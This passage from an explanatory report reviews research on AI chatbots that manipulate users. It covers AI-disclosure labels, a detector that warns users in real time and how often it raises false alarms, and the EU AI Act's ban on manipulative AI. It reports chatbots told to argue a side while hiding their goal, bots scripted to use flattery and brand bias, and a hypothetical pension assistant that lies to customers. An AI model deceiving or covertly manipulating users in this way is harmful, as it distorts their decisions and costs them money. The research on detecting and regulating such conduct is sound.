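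Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, went further and ran an equivalence test. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. These are the average shifts in support on a scale from 0 to 100:

| What people saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A label saying that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
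| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After they adjusted for differences between topics, the interval for the AI label's effect ran from −2.0 to 2.1, which is within that margin. The likely reason is that about 98% of people without a label already knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users this. The requirement may be valuable for other reasons, but it probably won't make chatbots less persuasive.

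Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do halved its effect. The notice quoted the chatbot's real instructions, including which side to argue for and the order to hide its goal. The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment also revealed an aim but had no clear effect, so the amount of detail may matter. Such notices depend on companies telling the truth, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want them to be legally binding and open to audit.

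### Warnings during the conversation

Software can also warn users while a chatbot is trying to influence them. One such interface reduced a harmful model's influence by 78%, but it relied on the model's own plan, which stated the tactic the model was about to use. Users of a real product would not have access to that plan.

Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone and found this unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, while a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. The experiment shows how much accurate warnings might help, but current software may not be able to produce them. Because every participant talked to a manipulative model, the experiment also can't show whether the warnings would discourage people from following good advice.

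In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that works from the text alone. A separate language model reads each reply, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barks if the model detects flattery, bias towards a brand or one of three other tactics. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use one of these tactics in 10 of its 28 replies.

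| Help given | Share of the chatbot's slanted suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference compared with no help. One slanted suggestion favoured a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warnings. But with just 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that this kind of warning is better than the others.

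The warnings worked even though people rarely reported noticing manipulation. Everyone could click a flag beside any suspicious reply, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

False alarms are a serious problem. In the group that could dismiss warnings, the detector caught about 8.7 of the 10 scripted tactics but also raised about 4.1 alarms during the 18 ordinary replies, so roughly a third of its alarms appear to have been false. A few may have been correct, because the chatbot sometimes departed from its script, but human checkers found manipulation in only about 2% of the ordinary replies they read.

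A much larger share of the detector's warnings would be wrong if the assistant manipulated users less often. Suppose that only 10 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative and the detector has the same error rates. It would catch about 9 of the 10 and raise about 224 false alarms, so 96% of its warnings would be wrong. Users would probably learn to ignore the warnings, or stop trusting good advice.

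### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people. A violation has several elements, and all of them must be present. Suppose that the pension company's assistant falsely tells customers that plan B has closed:

| Element | In this example |
|---|---|
| Somebody puts an AI system on the market, into service or to use | The company releases the assistant |
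| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | It lies about plan B |
| The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour | Customers stop considering plan B |
| It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | They think that they have only one option |
| They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made | They choose plan A |
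| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | They lose about £200 a month for life |

If the assistant told the truth and merely listed plan A first, the company would probably not break this rule, even if the order changed some decisions. The fifth element requires a baseline, but the law sets no numerical margin, so regulators and courts must decide what counts as "appreciably" or "significant".

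The ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone, despite the word "purposefully", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But rewarding a system for influencing users does not by itself break the law. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act doesn't cover research and development before a system reaches the market, apart from tests in the real world.

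The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. The guidelines are not binding, as LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act* notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means. The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

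The law may also be slow to catch gradual changes in what people want. Franklin and colleagues urged legislators to protect preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change someone's tastes long before the change led to a harmful decision. The law's final text still refers only to behaviour and decisions.

A company could therefore influence people covertly without breaking this rule. The chatbot that argued about basic income used a hidden technique on purpose, but it would be hard to show that a 1-point shift in opinion caused anyone significant harm. A company could also pass an equivalence test and still break the law. If the pension assistant lied to one customer in every 100, and the lie led each of them to choose plan A, the share of customers choosing that plan would rise by 1 point. That is inside a 2-point margin, but each customer who was lied to could lose £200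 a month for life.
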